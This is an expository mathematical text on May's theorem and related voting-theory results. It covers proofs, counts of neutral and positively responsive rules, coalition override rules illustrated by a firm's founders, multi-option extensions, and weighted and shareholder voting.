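Woeginger motivated the condition with university councils in which the chair abstains and the office rotates. The council's decision should then agree with the combined decisions it would reach under each possible chair. As Krukowski presents it, this condition replaces positive responsiveness, while anonymity, neutrality and the requirement that an unopposed option wins remain. Krukowski extends the result to any number of candidates, where the one with the most votes wins. With exactly three candidates, he must also assume that a candidate can't win when all the votes go to the other two, which follows from neutrality when there are four or more.

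Unlike May's conditions, reducibility compares results in groups of different sizes, so it needs a voting rule for each group size. Testing the partnership agreement against it would require first deciding how the firm would vote after one of the founders had left.

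## May's theorem and what anonymity adds to it

May's theorem states that when a fixed, finite set of voters chooses between two options, a voting rule is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive if and only if it is simple majority rule. May also listed a fourth condition, decisiveness, which excludes procedures such as majority voting in which both options win when the votes are equal. Most later authors leave it out because, as Li (2022) explains in *Formalizing May's Theorem*, it is already part of the definition of a function.

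Simple majority rule plainly meets the conditions. The work lies in showing that no other rule does.

### The proof

Let f be any rule that meets the three conditions, and let a and b be the numbers of votes for x and y.

Anonymity makes the outcome depend only on how many voters favor each of the two alternatives. With five voters, any of whom may be indifferent, there are 21 possible pairs of counts and therefore 3²¹ anonymous rules.

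Now suppose the counts are equal. Reversing every ballot leaves them unchanged, so f(−φ) = f(φ) by anonymity. Neutrality gives f(−φ) = −f(φ). Only 0 is its own negative, so the outcome is a tie. With five voters, this settles the counts 0–0, 1–1 and 2–2. The other 18 form nine mirror pairs, such as 3–1 and 1–3, and by neutrality the outcome for one count in a pair determines the outcome for the other. Each pair allows three choices, so 3⁹ = 19,683 rules are both anonymous and neutral, including the inverse majority rule.

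Positive responsiveness eliminates all but one of these. Suppose x leads by one vote. If one of x's voters abstained instead, the counts would be equal and the outcome would be a tie. Restoring the vote moves one ballot towards x, so x wins. Each further vote for x keeps x winning, so x wins with any lead. For a vote of four to one, we start from 1–1 with three abstentions, which is a tie, and let the three vote for x one after another. By neutrality, y also wins whenever it leads.

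Anonymity reduces profiles to counts and, together with neutrality, makes a 2–2 vote a tie. Neutrality alone does not guarantee a tie, because reversing (+1, +1, −1, −1, 0) gives a different profile, (−1, −1, +1, +1, 0), and a neutral rule may let x win the first and y the second. This happens under the partnership agreement, where voters 1 and 2 are the founders.

The proof relies on abstentions, which some committees forbid. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, give a version that works whether or not voters can abstain. It needs only a weaker form of positive responsiveness, under which an option that wins or ties must win outright once a voter switches to it from the other side. Llamazares used the same argument to compare simple majority rule with other anonymous, neutral and monotone rules, but this version also excludes ties when the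 votes are unequal. If x tied with y on two votes against three, a switch by one of y's voters would make x win 3–2, but by neutrality and anonymity a 3–2 vote should also be a tie.

The theorem depends on the rule covering every profile, including the evenly split ones. Suppose six people must all vote, and their rule gives outcomes only when the vote is not 3–3. Let 4–2 count as a tie, and 5–1 or 6–0 as a win. This rule meets all three conditions. Positive responsiveness does not exclude it because, when x ties with two votes against four, one voter switching to x leads to 3–3, where the rule gives no outcome. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, describe rules of this kind and restore the theorem by extending the condition to several voters switching at once. Two switches turn 2–4 into 4–2, so x must win there instead of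 tying. A 2020 version corrects the published article's statement of May's theorem.

Li checked the proof by computer, using Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from formal rules. The argument resembles Holliday and Pacuit's. A rule could disagree with simple majority rule in six ways. Neutrality reduces these to three, each of which leads to a contradiction. Much of the work went into proving facts that a reader would accept at a glance, for example that some series of exchanges turns any profile into any other with the same counts. Gammie had already begun a machine-checked proof in October 2008, in *Theory May*, using another proof assistant, Isabelle, although Li believed that the Coq proof was the first documented one. Gammie's proof covers a generalisation by Sen in which the group compares any number of options two at a time.

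### Independence of the conditions

None of the three conditions follows from the other two: for each, the table below includes a rule that violates it alone.

May went further in a 1953 note, which Gammie summarises, and showed that for any division of the conditions into two groups, some rule meets all the conditions in one group and none in the other. The table gives a five-voter example for every combination.

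| Rule | Anonymous | Neutral | Positively responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Simple majority, but x wins ties | yes | no | yes |
| The winner needs a lead of two votes | yes | yes | no |
| Ranked list of dictators | no | yes | yes |
| x wins if all five vote for it, otherwise a tie | yes | no | no |
| One dictator | no | yes | no |
| Ranked list of dictators, but x wins if all abstain | no | no | yes |
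| x wins if voter 1 votes for it, otherwise a tie | no | no | no |

A rule that violates just one condition can differ only slightly from simple majority rule, like the rule that gives ties to x, but it can also differ greatly. Without neutrality, x can win every vote. Without positive responsiveness, the option with fewer votes can always win, and without anonymity, one voter can defeat four.

### Two voters without anonymity

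For very small groups, we can find exactly how many rules anonymity excludes by counting all the rules that satisfy neutrality and positive responsiveness.

With two voters there are nine profiles. If both abstain, the outcome is a tie. In six others, somebody votes and nobody opposes them, so their option wins. The remaining two are (+1, −1) and its reverse. By neutrality, the outcome at one determines the outcome at the other, so the only choice left is whether voter 1's option wins, voter 2's option wins, or the two options tie when the voters disagree. Each choice satisfies positive responsiveness, because changing a ballot towards either option leaves that option unopposed.

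The three rules are therefore simple majority rule and two ranked lists of dictators, one with voter 1 at the top and the other with voter 2. As Fishburn notes, only simple majority rule has no dictator.

### Three voters: 45 rules

With three voters there are 27 profiles. In one, everyone abstains, and 14 have an unopposed option. The remaining 12 form six mirror pairs. Three of these pairs are duels, in which one voter abstains and the other two disagree. In the other three, one voter opposes the other two. If we could choose the six outcomes freely, there would be 3⁶ = 729 rules.

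Under positive responsiveness, the outcome in one case can determine the outcome in others. Suppose voter 1 wins or ties against voters 2 and 3. If voter 2 abstains instead, one ballot has moved towards voter 1's option, which must now win outright. So voter 1 beats voter 3 when voter 2 abstains and, by the same argument, beats voter 2 when voter 3 abstains. If voter 2 changes sides instead, voters 1 and 2 together must beat voter 3. Likewise, voters 1 and 3 together must beat voter 2.

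So at most one voter can hold out against the other two, and that voter wins every duel they take part in. There are no further constraints. For example, if a duel is tied and the third voter joins one side, that side must win, but this is the same requirement, because a voter who could hold out against the other two would have won the duel.

The count follows.

| When one voter stands against two | Choices left open | Number of rules |
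|---|---|---|
| The two always win | Three outcomes for each of three duels: 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| One particular voter ties | Which voter, and the outcome of the duel between the others: 3 × 3 | 9 |
| One particular voter wins | Which voter, and the outcome of the duel between the others: 3 × 3 | 9 |

The 27 rules in the top row agree with simple majority rule whenever all three vote, and differ only in duels. Under one rule, the more senior voter wins every duel. Under another, every duel is a tie except the one between voters 1 and 2, which voter 1 wins. Under a third, voter 1 beats voter 2, voter 2 beats voter 3 and voter 3 beats voter 1, and a fourth reverses all three results.

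In the middle row, the privileged voter in effect has two ballots and the others have one each. If both others oppose that voter, the result is a tie. If the privileged voter abstains and the other two disagree, they may tie or one of them may have priority.

The bottom row contains the nine rules under which one person decides whenever they vote. Six are ranked lists of dictators, in which the highest-ranked voter who doesn't abstain decides. In the other three, the other two voters decide by majority when the dictator abstains, as in the hiring committee whose chair decides alone unless indifferent.

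Only these nine rules ever let a smaller number of voters defeat a larger one. With three voters, the smaller side can only be one person, and under positive responsiveness, anyone who can beat two others is a dictator. A minority of two or more can defeat a larger number only if there are at least five voters, as in the partnership.

Exactly one of the 45 rules is anonymous. The rules in the lower two rows single out a voter, so exchanging ballots can change their results. In the top row, when voters 1 and 2 exchange ballots in a duel, anonymity requires the outcome to stay the same, while neutrality requires it to reverse. An anonymous rule in that row must therefore make every duel a tie, so it is simple majority rule.

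Many of the 45 rules differ only in which voter has which role, and there are 11 kinds if we ignore who is who. Fishburn lists the weighted rules for three voters, and 31 of the 45 are weighted rules that give every voter a positive weight. The other 14 are all in the top row. One of them is the rule under which voter 1 wins the duel with voter 2 and the other duels are ties. No weights produce this rule, because voter 1 would need more weight than voter 2, yet both would need the same weight as voter 3.

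### Conditions that can replace anonymity

Fishburn replaces anonymity with weak nonreversibility, which also reduces the 45 rules to one. Under this condition, if x wins and one of its supporters then abstains, x may drop to a tie, but y may not win outright. Bengt Hansson suggested a closely related idea to Fishburn, that the effect should not be greater than the cause.

The argument that this leads to simple majority rule starts with one vote on each side. If x won, its supporter could abstain, and y would then win unopposed. Weak nonreversibility forbids this, and the same argument applies to y, so 1–1 is a tie. Positive responsiveness then gives a 2–1 vote to the side with two. If x won a 2–2 vote, one of its supporters could abstain, and y would win 2–1, which is again forbidden. So 2–2 is a tie too, and so on for larger numbers.

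Like cancellation, weak nonreversibility limits the weight of every ballot. The partnership agreement violates it, because the two founders' votes beat three opposing votes, but the other side wins outright if one founder abstains. Someone who thinks the founders deserve a larger say would have no reason to accept the condition.

Holliday and Pacuit use another substitute, a pair of conditions that compare electorates of different sizes. Homogeneity requires that an option which wins or ties still does so when we add a copy of every voter. Block preservation requires the same when we add one voter for each possible strict ranking, which with two options means one for x and one for y. Together with neutrality and their weak form of positive responsiveness, these conditions imply that an option with more votes wins.

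The argument rules out a win or tie for x with two votes against three by deriving a contradiction. If x did win or tie, then by homogeneity it would still do so with four copies of every voter, when it has eight votes against twelve. But y wins when two people vote for it and nobody opposes it. If nine balanced pairs are added, y has eleven votes against nine and at least ties, by block preservation. If one of x's voters then switches to y, y wins outright by twelve to eight, which contradicts x's win or tie with the same votes.

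The partnership agreement fails block preservation if we apply it to smaller groups of the same partners. Suppose partner 5 is the only voter and votes for y, so y wins. Founder 1 then joins and votes for x, while partner 3 joins and votes for y, and y wins by two to one. Next, founder 2 joins and votes for x, while partner 4 joins and votes for y. The founders now agree, so x wins, although the two newcomers were evenly divided.

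These conditions do not determine the outcome of a tie. Holliday and Pacuit describe a rule that meets all of them but lets one of two designated people decide when those two are the only voters and disagree. The comparison between electorates may also be unfair. A firm with five partners may have good reason to change its voting rule when it grows. Defenders of unequal rules can reject homogeneity or block preservation on that ground, but not anonymity, which applies to a single fixed group.

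### Three or more options

Arrow objected that many methods meet May's conditions when there are more than two options. Suppose, for example, that seven voters rank x, y and z. Three choose the order y, x, z, two choose x, z, y, one chooses x, y, z, and one chooses z, y, x. Plurality voting, which counts first places, gives a tie between x and y with three each. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, gives x nine points, y eight and z four, so x wins. But in pairwise votes, y beats both x and z by four to three. All three methods treat voters alike and options alike, and under each, a winner that rises from last place to first on one ballot becomes the sole winner.

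Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, show that plurality rule is the only rule that meets May's conditions, even with more than two options, if each voter can only name one option or abstain. For example, suppose a rule lets b win or tie when a has four votes, b three and c two. If a and b are exchanged on every ballot, neutrality requires that a win or tie with three votes against b's four. If one voter then moves from b to a, positive responsiveness makes a the sole winner. But the counts are now the original ones, so by anonymity b must still win or tie, which is a contradiction. The defence is conditional because Goodin and List do not claim that ballots should collect so little information, which leaves out, for instance, which option a voter likes least.

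Horan and colleagues keep full rankings and add Nash independence, which requires that removing options that did not win leaves the winners unchanged. An option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes must then win, if no voter is indifferent and responsiveness again covers several voters at once. On most wider sets of profiles, no rule meets all the conditions. The conflict already appears in Condorcet's cycle, where three voters rank the options abc, bca and cab. Anonymity and neutrality require all three options to tie.

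Now let the second voter become indifferent between c and a. This improves a relative to c, so by positive responsiveness a must still be among the winners, c must drop out, and only b could tie with a. Nash independence rules out that tie because a beats b by two to one, so a wins alone. Nash independence then requires a to win a vote between a and c as well, but that vote is now a tie.

Holliday and Pacuit avoid this impossibility by adding different conditions to May's. The two important ones are positive involvement and near immunity to spoilers. Positive involvement requires that an option which wins or ties still does so when someone who ranks it first joins the electorate. Near immunity to spoilers requires that if a would be the only winner without b, and a beats b head to head, then a still wins or ties when b enters and loses. The Borda count fails this condition in the example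 with seven voters, because y would beat x without z and also beats z, but x wins when z takes part. Holliday and Pacuit think the 2000 presidential election in Florida was plausibly a failure of this kind under plurality voting.

If a rule for up to three options also satisfies homogeneity and block preservation, it must choose from the winners under Minimax, which picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Suppose four voters rank a, b, c, three rank b, c, a, and two rank c, a, b. Then a beats b by 6–3, b beats c by 7–2 and c beats a by 5–4. Each option loses once, a by one vote, b by three and c by five, so Minimax picks a.

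The other conditions exclude b and c. They imply that an option that beats every other in pairwise votes must win alone. If c won or tied, it would have to keep that result after four more people joined with the ranking c, b, a, but b would then beat both a and c by 7–6. If b won or tied, it would have to keep that result after two people joined with the ranking b, a, c, but a would then beat both others by 6–5. The argument for some other cycles uses homogeneity and block preservation again. The theorem does not settle which option wins when several tie under Minimax, although such ties become rare as the number of voters grows.

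The Borda count meets every one of Holliday and Pacuit's conditions except near immunity to spoilers. Someone who prefers it to Minimax must therefore accept that a losing third option can change which of the other two wins. Defenders of the Borda count can reply that a voter who places z between x and y has told us something about how strongly they prefer x to y, which a ranking of only two options cannot show.

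## How a coalition can override the majority

Any two winning coalitions share a voter. Bartholdi and colleagues prove the converse in Lemma 1 of their paper. For any family of coalitions in which every two share a member, some neutral and positively responsive voting rule makes every coalition in the family a winning one. These coalitions can be large or small, so two people can form a winning coalition in an electorate of a million.

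The proof constructs an override rule. If every member of some coalition in the family votes for the same option, x or y, that option wins. Otherwise the option with more votes wins, and equal numbers give a tie. The partnership agreement is the simplest interesting case, with the two founders as the only coalition in the family. A coalition with an abstaining member is not unanimous, so simple majority decides unless another coalition is unanimous.

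### The proof

The rule has to give every profile exactly one outcome. It could fail only if one coalition voted unanimously for x while another voted unanimously for y, which is impossible because the two coalitions share a member, who cannot have voted for both.

To show that the rule is neutral, we reverse every ballot. A coalition that was unanimous for x is now unanimous for y, and a divided coalition is still divided. So if a coalition decided the original vote, the same coalition decides the reversed vote for the other alternative. If no coalition did, simple majority decides both votes, and simple majority is neutral.

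For positive responsiveness, suppose x wins or ties, and one ballot then moves towards x.

1. Before the move, no coalition was unanimous for y, because y would have won.
2. After the move, there is still no such coalition, because nobody has moved towards y.
3. If some coalition is now unanimous for x, x wins.
4. If none is, none was unanimous for x before the move either, because a ballot for x stays a ballot for x. Simple majority therefore decided the original vote and also decides the new one. Since x had at least as many votes as y before, it now has more, and it wins.

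For example, suppose founder 1 votes for x, partner 3 votes for y, and the others abstain. The result is a tie. If founder 2 now votes for x, the founders agree and x wins by step 3. If instead partner 4 votes for x, x leads by two to one and wins by step 4.

The overlap between coalitions matters only for the first part, where it guarantees a single outcome. By May's theorem, a rule built this way cannot be anonymous unless it is simple majority rule.

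### The general form

The argument for positive responsiveness needs very little from the coalitions. It works for any neutral, monotone rule g, if simple majority settles the ties that g leaves. Write m for simple majority rule and define

f(φ) = g(φ) if g(φ) is +1 or −1, and f(φ) = m(φ) if g(φ) = 0.

The new rule f is neutral because reversing the ballots reverses g's winner, leaves g's ties as ties and reverses m. To check positive responsiveness, suppose x wins or ties under f and a ballot moves towards x. If g chose x before the move, it still does, because g is monotone. Otherwise g gave a tie and x had at least as many votes as y. After the move, g either chooses x or still gives a tie. If it still gives a tie, x now has more votes than y and wins under f. Lemma 1 is the special case in which g chooses whatever the coalition unanimously supports and otherwise gives a tie.

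Any neutral and positively responsive rule can replace simple majority rule, m, as the fallback. A group can therefore use several stages, each settling the ties left by the one before.

Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou come closest to this general form. In their version, a unanimous coalition wins and otherwise any neutral, strategy-proof rule decides. They prove that the combined rule is also neutral and strategy-proof. They assume there are enough coalitions that one is always unanimous when everyone votes, so the fallback rule matters only when somebody abstains. For the partnership, this takes seven coalitions: the two founders together, and the six trios of one founder and two others. The combined rule may violate the tie clause, since the fallback could be the rule that always declares a tie, but it satisfies the clause if the fallback does.

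The first stage often changes nothing. Llamazares showed that if g is anonymous, like a vote-lead rule or a unanimity rule for the whole group, f is just simple majority rule, because g never picks a different winner from the majority's. The same happens when g is simple majority with a two-way veto for voter 1. The veto produces a tie, which the majority then settles, so the veto has no effect. To override a majority, the first stage must sometimes give victory to the option with fewer votes, not just block the majority's choice.

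### Five voters

When all five partners vote, there are 32 profiles, and the agreement contradicts the majority in only two of them, (+1, +1, −1, −1, −1) and its reverse. If partners can also abstain, there are 243 profiles, and the agreement still contradicts the majority in only those two. In six more, such as (+1, +1, −1, −1, 0), the votes are equal and the founders' agreement breaks the tie.

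The founders' override changes the outcome in only two of the 32 profiles, but it has a larger effect on the partners' power. Under simple majority rule, each partner has a 3/8 chance of casting the deciding vote. The override raises this to 1/2 for each founder and lowers it to 1/4 for each of the others. To see why, suppose founder 2 votes for x. If founder 1 does too, x wins. If founder 1 votes for y, the founders' votes cancel out and the other three decide, choosing y half the time. Founder 1's vote therefore decides the outcome with probability 1/2. Partner 3's vote is decisive only if the founders disagree and partners 4 and 5 also disagree, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

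The two founders thus gain 1/8 each, and the other three lose 1/8 each. As for results, a founder is on the winning side in 24 of the 32 profiles and each of the others in 20, compared with 22 for each voter under simple majority rule.

Other families of coalitions give other divisions of power. With five voters, any three who agree already win under simple majority rule, so only single voters and pairs can override the majority. If every two pairs must overlap, then either all the pairs share one voter or they are the three pairs that can be formed from three people. That leaves seven kinds of rule, ignoring which voter has which role. The table lists them with each voter's chance of being decisive when everyone votes.

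| Coalitions that override | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Profiles where the minority wins (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| {1,2}, {1,3} | 5/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 6 |
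| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {1,5} | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 8 |
| {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

These are all the neutral, monotone rules for five voters that never tie when everyone votes. Belonging to an overriding pair does not necessarily raise a voter's chance of being decisive. When voter 1 can override with voter 2 or with voter 3, voters 2 and 3 each have a 3/8 chance of being decisive, the same as under simple majority rule. When voter 1 can override with any other voter, the other four each have only a 1/8 chance, because voter 1 loses only if all four vote the other way.

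### Larger electorates

Suppose the firm grows to 1,001 partners and keeps its agreement, so that the two founders can defeat the other 999. Each founder's chance of being decisive is still 1/2, by the same calculation as before. Everyone else's is about 0.013, half of the 0.025 they would have under simple majority rule. The outcome now contradicts the majority in about 24 per cent of the full-turnout profiles, up from 6 per cent with five partners. This is because the founders agree with each other half the time, and when they do, a majority of all the partners opposes them almost half the time.

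The lemma applies to each electorate separately, so a firm can keep the same two-person coalition as it grows without contradicting it. However, Holliday and Pacuit showed that the resulting series of rules must violate homogeneity or block preservation.

A committee can have even more power than the founders. Suppose an electorate of 1,000 includes a committee of three. The committee decides by simple majority, and the other 997 ballots count only if the committee ties. If two members vote for x and everyone else votes for y, x wins with 2 votes against 998. The rule is still neutral and positively responsive, because it has the general form, with the committee's majority vote as g.

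When everyone votes, the three committee members cannot tie, so the committee always decides. Each member then has a 1/2 chance of being decisive, and the other 997 voters have none. Those 997 votes count only if all three members abstain, or if one abstains and the other two disagree, which happens in seven of the committee's 27 possible profiles. In about 47 per cent of full-turnout profiles, the committee chooses the option that most of the electorate rejects, only slightly less often than a coin toss would.

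The three pairs of committee members overlap, so Lemma 1 also gives an override rule for them. The two rules agree when everyone votes but can differ when two members abstain. The remaining member then decides alone under the committee rule, even against 997 opponents, but the 997 win under the override rule because no pair is unanimous.

Bartholdi and colleagues give a milder example with the same numbers. They divide 1,000 voters into three counties, two with one voter each and one with the other 998. Each county chooses by majority, and the option that wins more counties wins. The two single voters can defeat the 998 if they agree, but if they disagree, the 998 decide. The 998 therefore have a say in half of all profiles in which everyone votes, whereas under the committee rule they have none.

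### Where the construction fails

The construction fails if two coalitions with no member in common both have the power to override the majority. Suppose partners 3 and 4 are given the same right as the founders. If the two pairs back different options, the instructions produce two winners and so don't define a voting rule.

The firm can make the idea work by consulting the pairs in order, as Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou do. If the founders agree, they decide. If they don't, partners 3 and 4 decide if they agree, and otherwise the majority decides. Each stage breaks the ties left by the one before, so the rule satisfies both conditions. But partners 3 and 4 are not a winning coalition, because the founders can still defeat them.

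With five partners, this second pair never defeats a majority when everyone votes, because one founder is always on its side, but with seven voters it can. In the hiring example with seven professors, suppose the two full professors disagree, both associate professors want x, and all three assistant professors want y. Then x wins with three votes against four.

The construction also fails if a coalition can impose only one of the options. Suppose the founders can impose x by agreeing on it but cannot impose y. If they vote for x and the others vote for y, x wins. If all five voters then reverse their votes, x wins again because the majority now supports it, which violates neutrality. The rule still satisfies positive responsiveness, because a ballot that moves towards x can never undo the founders' agreement on it. Coalitions with this limited power also need not overlap, as under the club's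 rule.

The third problem arises if the group declares a tie whenever no coalition is unanimous. Suppose the founders decide if they agree and the vote is otherwise a tie. This rule is neutral and monotone, but it violates the tie clause. If the founders split one vote to one, the result is a tie, and it is still a tie at four votes to one when all three other partners vote for x. These three partners never affect the outcome. The rule gives a tie in 189 of the 243 profiles, compared with 45 under the partnership agreement. Bartholdi and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, but only to convey the idea behind a more technical construction. For the theorem they use Lemma 1, which lets the majority decide when no coalition is unanimous.

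A defect in the fallback rule carries over to the combined rule, just as a defect in the coalitions does. If the fallback gives ties to x, the combined rule is not neutral, and if the fallback requires a lead of two votes, the combined rule violates the tie clause.

### Three or more options

The construction also works when voters rank several options. Given a family of coalitions in which any two share a voter, an option wins alone if all members of some coalition rank it first. Otherwise a fallback rule decides, and it may declare several winners. The outcome is always well defined because a voter shared by two coalitions has only one first choice, so the coalitions cannot force different winners.

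If the fallback rule is neutral, so is the combined rule, since renaming the options also renames the coalition's first choice. Positive responsiveness also carries over. Suppose x is among the winners and rises on one ballot. Any coalition that agreed on x still does, and no coalition can newly agree on a different option, because no other option has gained a first place. If a coalition now agrees on x, then x wins alone. Otherwise the fallback rule decides both before and after the change, and x wins alone because that rule is positively responsive by assumption.

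With more than two options, authors define positive responsiveness differently, but the argument works for all of the usual definitions. Holliday and Pacuit use a weak one, in which a winner that moves from last place to first on a ballot must win alone. Horan and colleagues use a stronger one. If a winner rises past another option on one ballot, it must keep winning, the option it passed must not win, and no new option may become a winner. Under the strongest definition, a winner that rises at all on a ballot must win alone.

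The choice of fallback rule depends on which version of positive responsiveness the group wants. When nobody is indifferent between options, the Borda count satisfies all three versions, as does every other scoring rule that gives each place more points than the next. Plurality voting satisfies only the weak version, because it ignores a rise from third place to second. Horan and colleagues also describe a variant of a rule by Duncan Black that satisfies their version but not the strongest one. It chooses the options that no other option beats in a pairwise majority vote, and if there are none, it uses the Borda count.

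Suppose the five partners choose between x, y and z, with the Borda count as the fallback. Both founders rank the options z, x, y, and the other three rank them x, y, z. The Borda count would give x eight points, z four and y three, but the founders agree on z, so z wins.

A coalition has less power here than it does with two options, because its members can share a preference without sharing a first choice. Suppose founder 1 ranks the options z, x, y, founder 2 ranks them x, y, z, and the other three rank them y, z, x. Both founders prefer x to y, but they disagree about first place, so the Borda count decides. Option y wins with seven points, ahead of z with five and x with three. Without z, both founders would put x first and x would win. Adding z, a losing option, therefore changes the winner from x to y, which violates Nash independence.

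A coalition of one person does not have this problem. Horan and colleagues point out that a ranked list of dictators, adapted to several options, is neutral, positively responsive and Nash independent. The first person's favourite wins, and if that person has several favourites, the next person on the list chooses among them.

Disagreement about first place also gives the founders a reason to misreport their preferences. In the last example, the winner is y, which founder 1 ranks last. If founder 1 instead reported x as first choice, founders 1 and 2 would agree on first place and x would win.

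## Weighted votes, districts and committees

Many organisations use voting rules that treat two options alike but let a smaller number of voters beat a larger one, though few would write an override rule into their statutes. Companies count shares, countries elect parliaments by district, and some committees ask their senior members first. A single description covers all these rules when everyone votes and ties are impossible.

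### Lists of winning coalitions

When everyone votes for x or y under a neutral, monotone rule that never produces a tie, some groups get their way whenever their members vote for one option and everybody else votes for the other. The set of these groups has two properties.

1. For any group and its complement (the voters outside it), exactly one of the two is on the list.
2. If a group is on the list, so is every larger group that contains it.

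Suppose a group votes for x and everyone else votes for y. One option must win, so either the group or its complement gets its way, and by neutrality the same side would win if the two sides swapped options. By monotonicity, any larger group that contains a winning group also wins, because it consists of the winning group plus some voters who have moved to its side.

Conversely, any list with these two properties defines a rule under which x wins if the people who vote for it form a group on the list, and y wins otherwise. This rule never ties. It is neutral because reversing the ballots replaces x's supporters with their complement, and it is monotone by the second property. So the rules and the lists match one to one.

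The second property can't be dropped. If there are three voters and the winning groups are each single voter and the whole group, the list contains exactly one of each group and its complement. But x then wins with one vote, loses with two and wins with three.

The groups on a list are the rule's winning coalitions, so any two of them share a member. Pawelski and Szepietowski (2025), in *Counting Self-Dual Monotone Boolean Functions*, prove that the lists are exactly the families of pairwise overlapping groups to which no other group can be added without breaking the overlap. Any overlapping family, such as one whose only group is the two founders, can therefore be extended to a complete list.

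Mathematicians have counted these lists under several names. The table gives the totals, the number of kinds if we ignore who has which role, and the number of rules that weighted votes can reproduce.

| Voters | Rules | Kinds | Rules that weights can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 81 | 7 | 81 |
| 6 | 2,646 | 30 | 1,684 |
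| 7 | 1,422,564 | 716 | 122,921 |

With three voters, the four rules are simple majority rule and three dictatorships. With four voters, there are four dictatorships, four rules that ignore one person and let the other three decide by majority, and four in which one person wins with the support of any other voter. With five voters, the seven kinds of rule are the seven families of overriding pairs and single voters found earlier. Counting every way to assign the five voters to the roles in each kind gives 1 + 10 + 30 + 10 + 20 + 5 + 5 = 81 rules.

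There are about 230 billion rules for eight voters. For nine, Brouwer, Mills and colleagues found 423,295,099,074,735,261,880 in *Counting families of mutually intersecting sets* (2013), and Pawelski and Szepietowski confirmed that figure by a different method. Nobody has published the total for ten.

### Weighted votes

Under a weighted rule, each voter has a fixed number of votes, and the option with the larger total wins. Every such rule is neutral, since reversing every ballot reverses the difference between the totals. The rule is positively responsive if every weight is above zero, because changing any ballot then changes the difference. A voter with weight zero can't break a tie.

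Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou describe a hiring committee that uses a weighted rule. Its two full professors have four votes each, its two associate professors two each and its three assistant professors one each, so a candidate needs eight of the 15 votes.

These weights give the same result as the sequence of consultations in the earlier example. Two full professors who agree give their candidate eight votes. If they disagree, the score is 4–4, and two associates who agree bring their candidate's total to eight. If the associates disagree too, the score is 6–6 and the assistants decide by majority.

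The sequence saves time spent assessing candidates. If each professor is equally likely to favour either candidate, the committee consults 3.6 people on average instead of seven.

For some other rules, a suitable sequence is much harder to find. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou's method starts from the smallest winning coalitions, those that would stop winning if they lost any member. The hiring committee has 15 of them, and in any vote at least one is unanimous. If professor 7 is chosen to go last, the method removes the eight coalitions that include 7. If none of the other seven coalitions is unanimous, the unanimous one must include professor 7, so 7's ballot gives the result.

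The committee could stop there and consult the seven coalitions one after another. The method shortens the sequence by replacing a coalition with a smaller group inside it. The smaller group must share a member with every coalition already crossed off. Professors 5 and 6 replace four coalitions, and professors 3 and 4 replace two more. If professor 4 goes last instead, the method can produce a quite different sequence for the same rule: {1,2}, {3,5,7}, {3,6,7}, {3,5,6} and then 4.

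Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou let a group decide only if at least one member of each earlier group voted the same way. This condition matters when members abstain. Suppose professor 1 votes for y, professor 2 abstains, the associates vote for x and the assistants vote for y. Without the condition, the associates would decide because the full professors don't agree, and x would win although y leads by seven weighted votes to four. With the condition, the associates can't decide because no full professor supports x, and the assistants can't decide because no associate supports y. The choice then passes to a fallback rule such as simple majority.

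### Weights and influence

In the hiring committee, influence happens to be proportional to weight because of the numbers chosen. A full professor has weight 4 and a decisive chance of 1/2, an associate has weight 2 and a chance of 1/4, and an assistant has weight 1 and a chance of 1/8. Fishburn points out that weights of 4, 3 and 2, of 11, 9 and 3, and of 100, 97 and 96 all define the same rule for three voters. When all three vote, that rule is simple majority rule, and each voter has a decisive chance of 1/2.

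The weights matter only when somebody abstains, so Fishburn treats abstention as a third choice, as likely as a vote for x or for y. For each voter, he counts the combinations of the other two voters' choices, out of nine, in which that voter can change the result. The counts are seven, five and three, or 47, 33 and 20 per cent of the total. A voter's weight is a poor guide to power on either measure, because the outcome depends only on how sums of weights compare.

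The most common weighted votes are those of shareholders. *Corporate Voting* (Miller 2017) cites the default in Delaware company law, which gives each share one vote, and models it as the shareholder majority rule, which is neutral. But Delaware's default also requires a resolution to win a majority of the shares present. With 40 shares for, 35 against and 25 present but abstaining, a resolution fails. It also fails with 35 for and 40 against, so the default is biased towards rejection.

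Whether share voting is anonymous depends on whether a ballot includes the voter's shareholding. Miller treats holdings as part of the input, so two shareholders who swap votes also swap shares, and the result stays the same. If each shareholder's holding is fixed and only the votes are swapped, the result can change when one holds 600 shares and the other 100.

Miller also gives a reason for making votes proportional to shares. Under a square-root rule, someone with 100 shares would have ten votes, but could get twenty by dividing the shares among four holding companies with 25 each.

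### What weights cannot reproduce

Weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 give the same winning coalitions as the partnership agreement. The two founders together have four of the seven votes, as do one founder and any two of the other partners, while the three other partners have three. Knuth's *Number of nonisomorphic self-dual monotone Boolean functions of n variables* (2005) lists this rule as one of four such functions for five voters in which every vote can affect the outcome. The other three have weights 1, 1, 1, 1, 1; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1; and 3, 1, 1, 1, 1.

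When voters can abstain, the weighted rule and the agreement give different results in 36 of the 243 profiles. In all 36, exactly one of the two founders abstains.

| Votes cast | Partnership agreement | Weights 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder 1 for x, partner 3 for y | tie | x wins |
| Founder 1 for x, partners 3 and 4 for y | y wins | tie |
| Founder 1 for x, partners 3, 4 and 5 for y | y wins | y wins |

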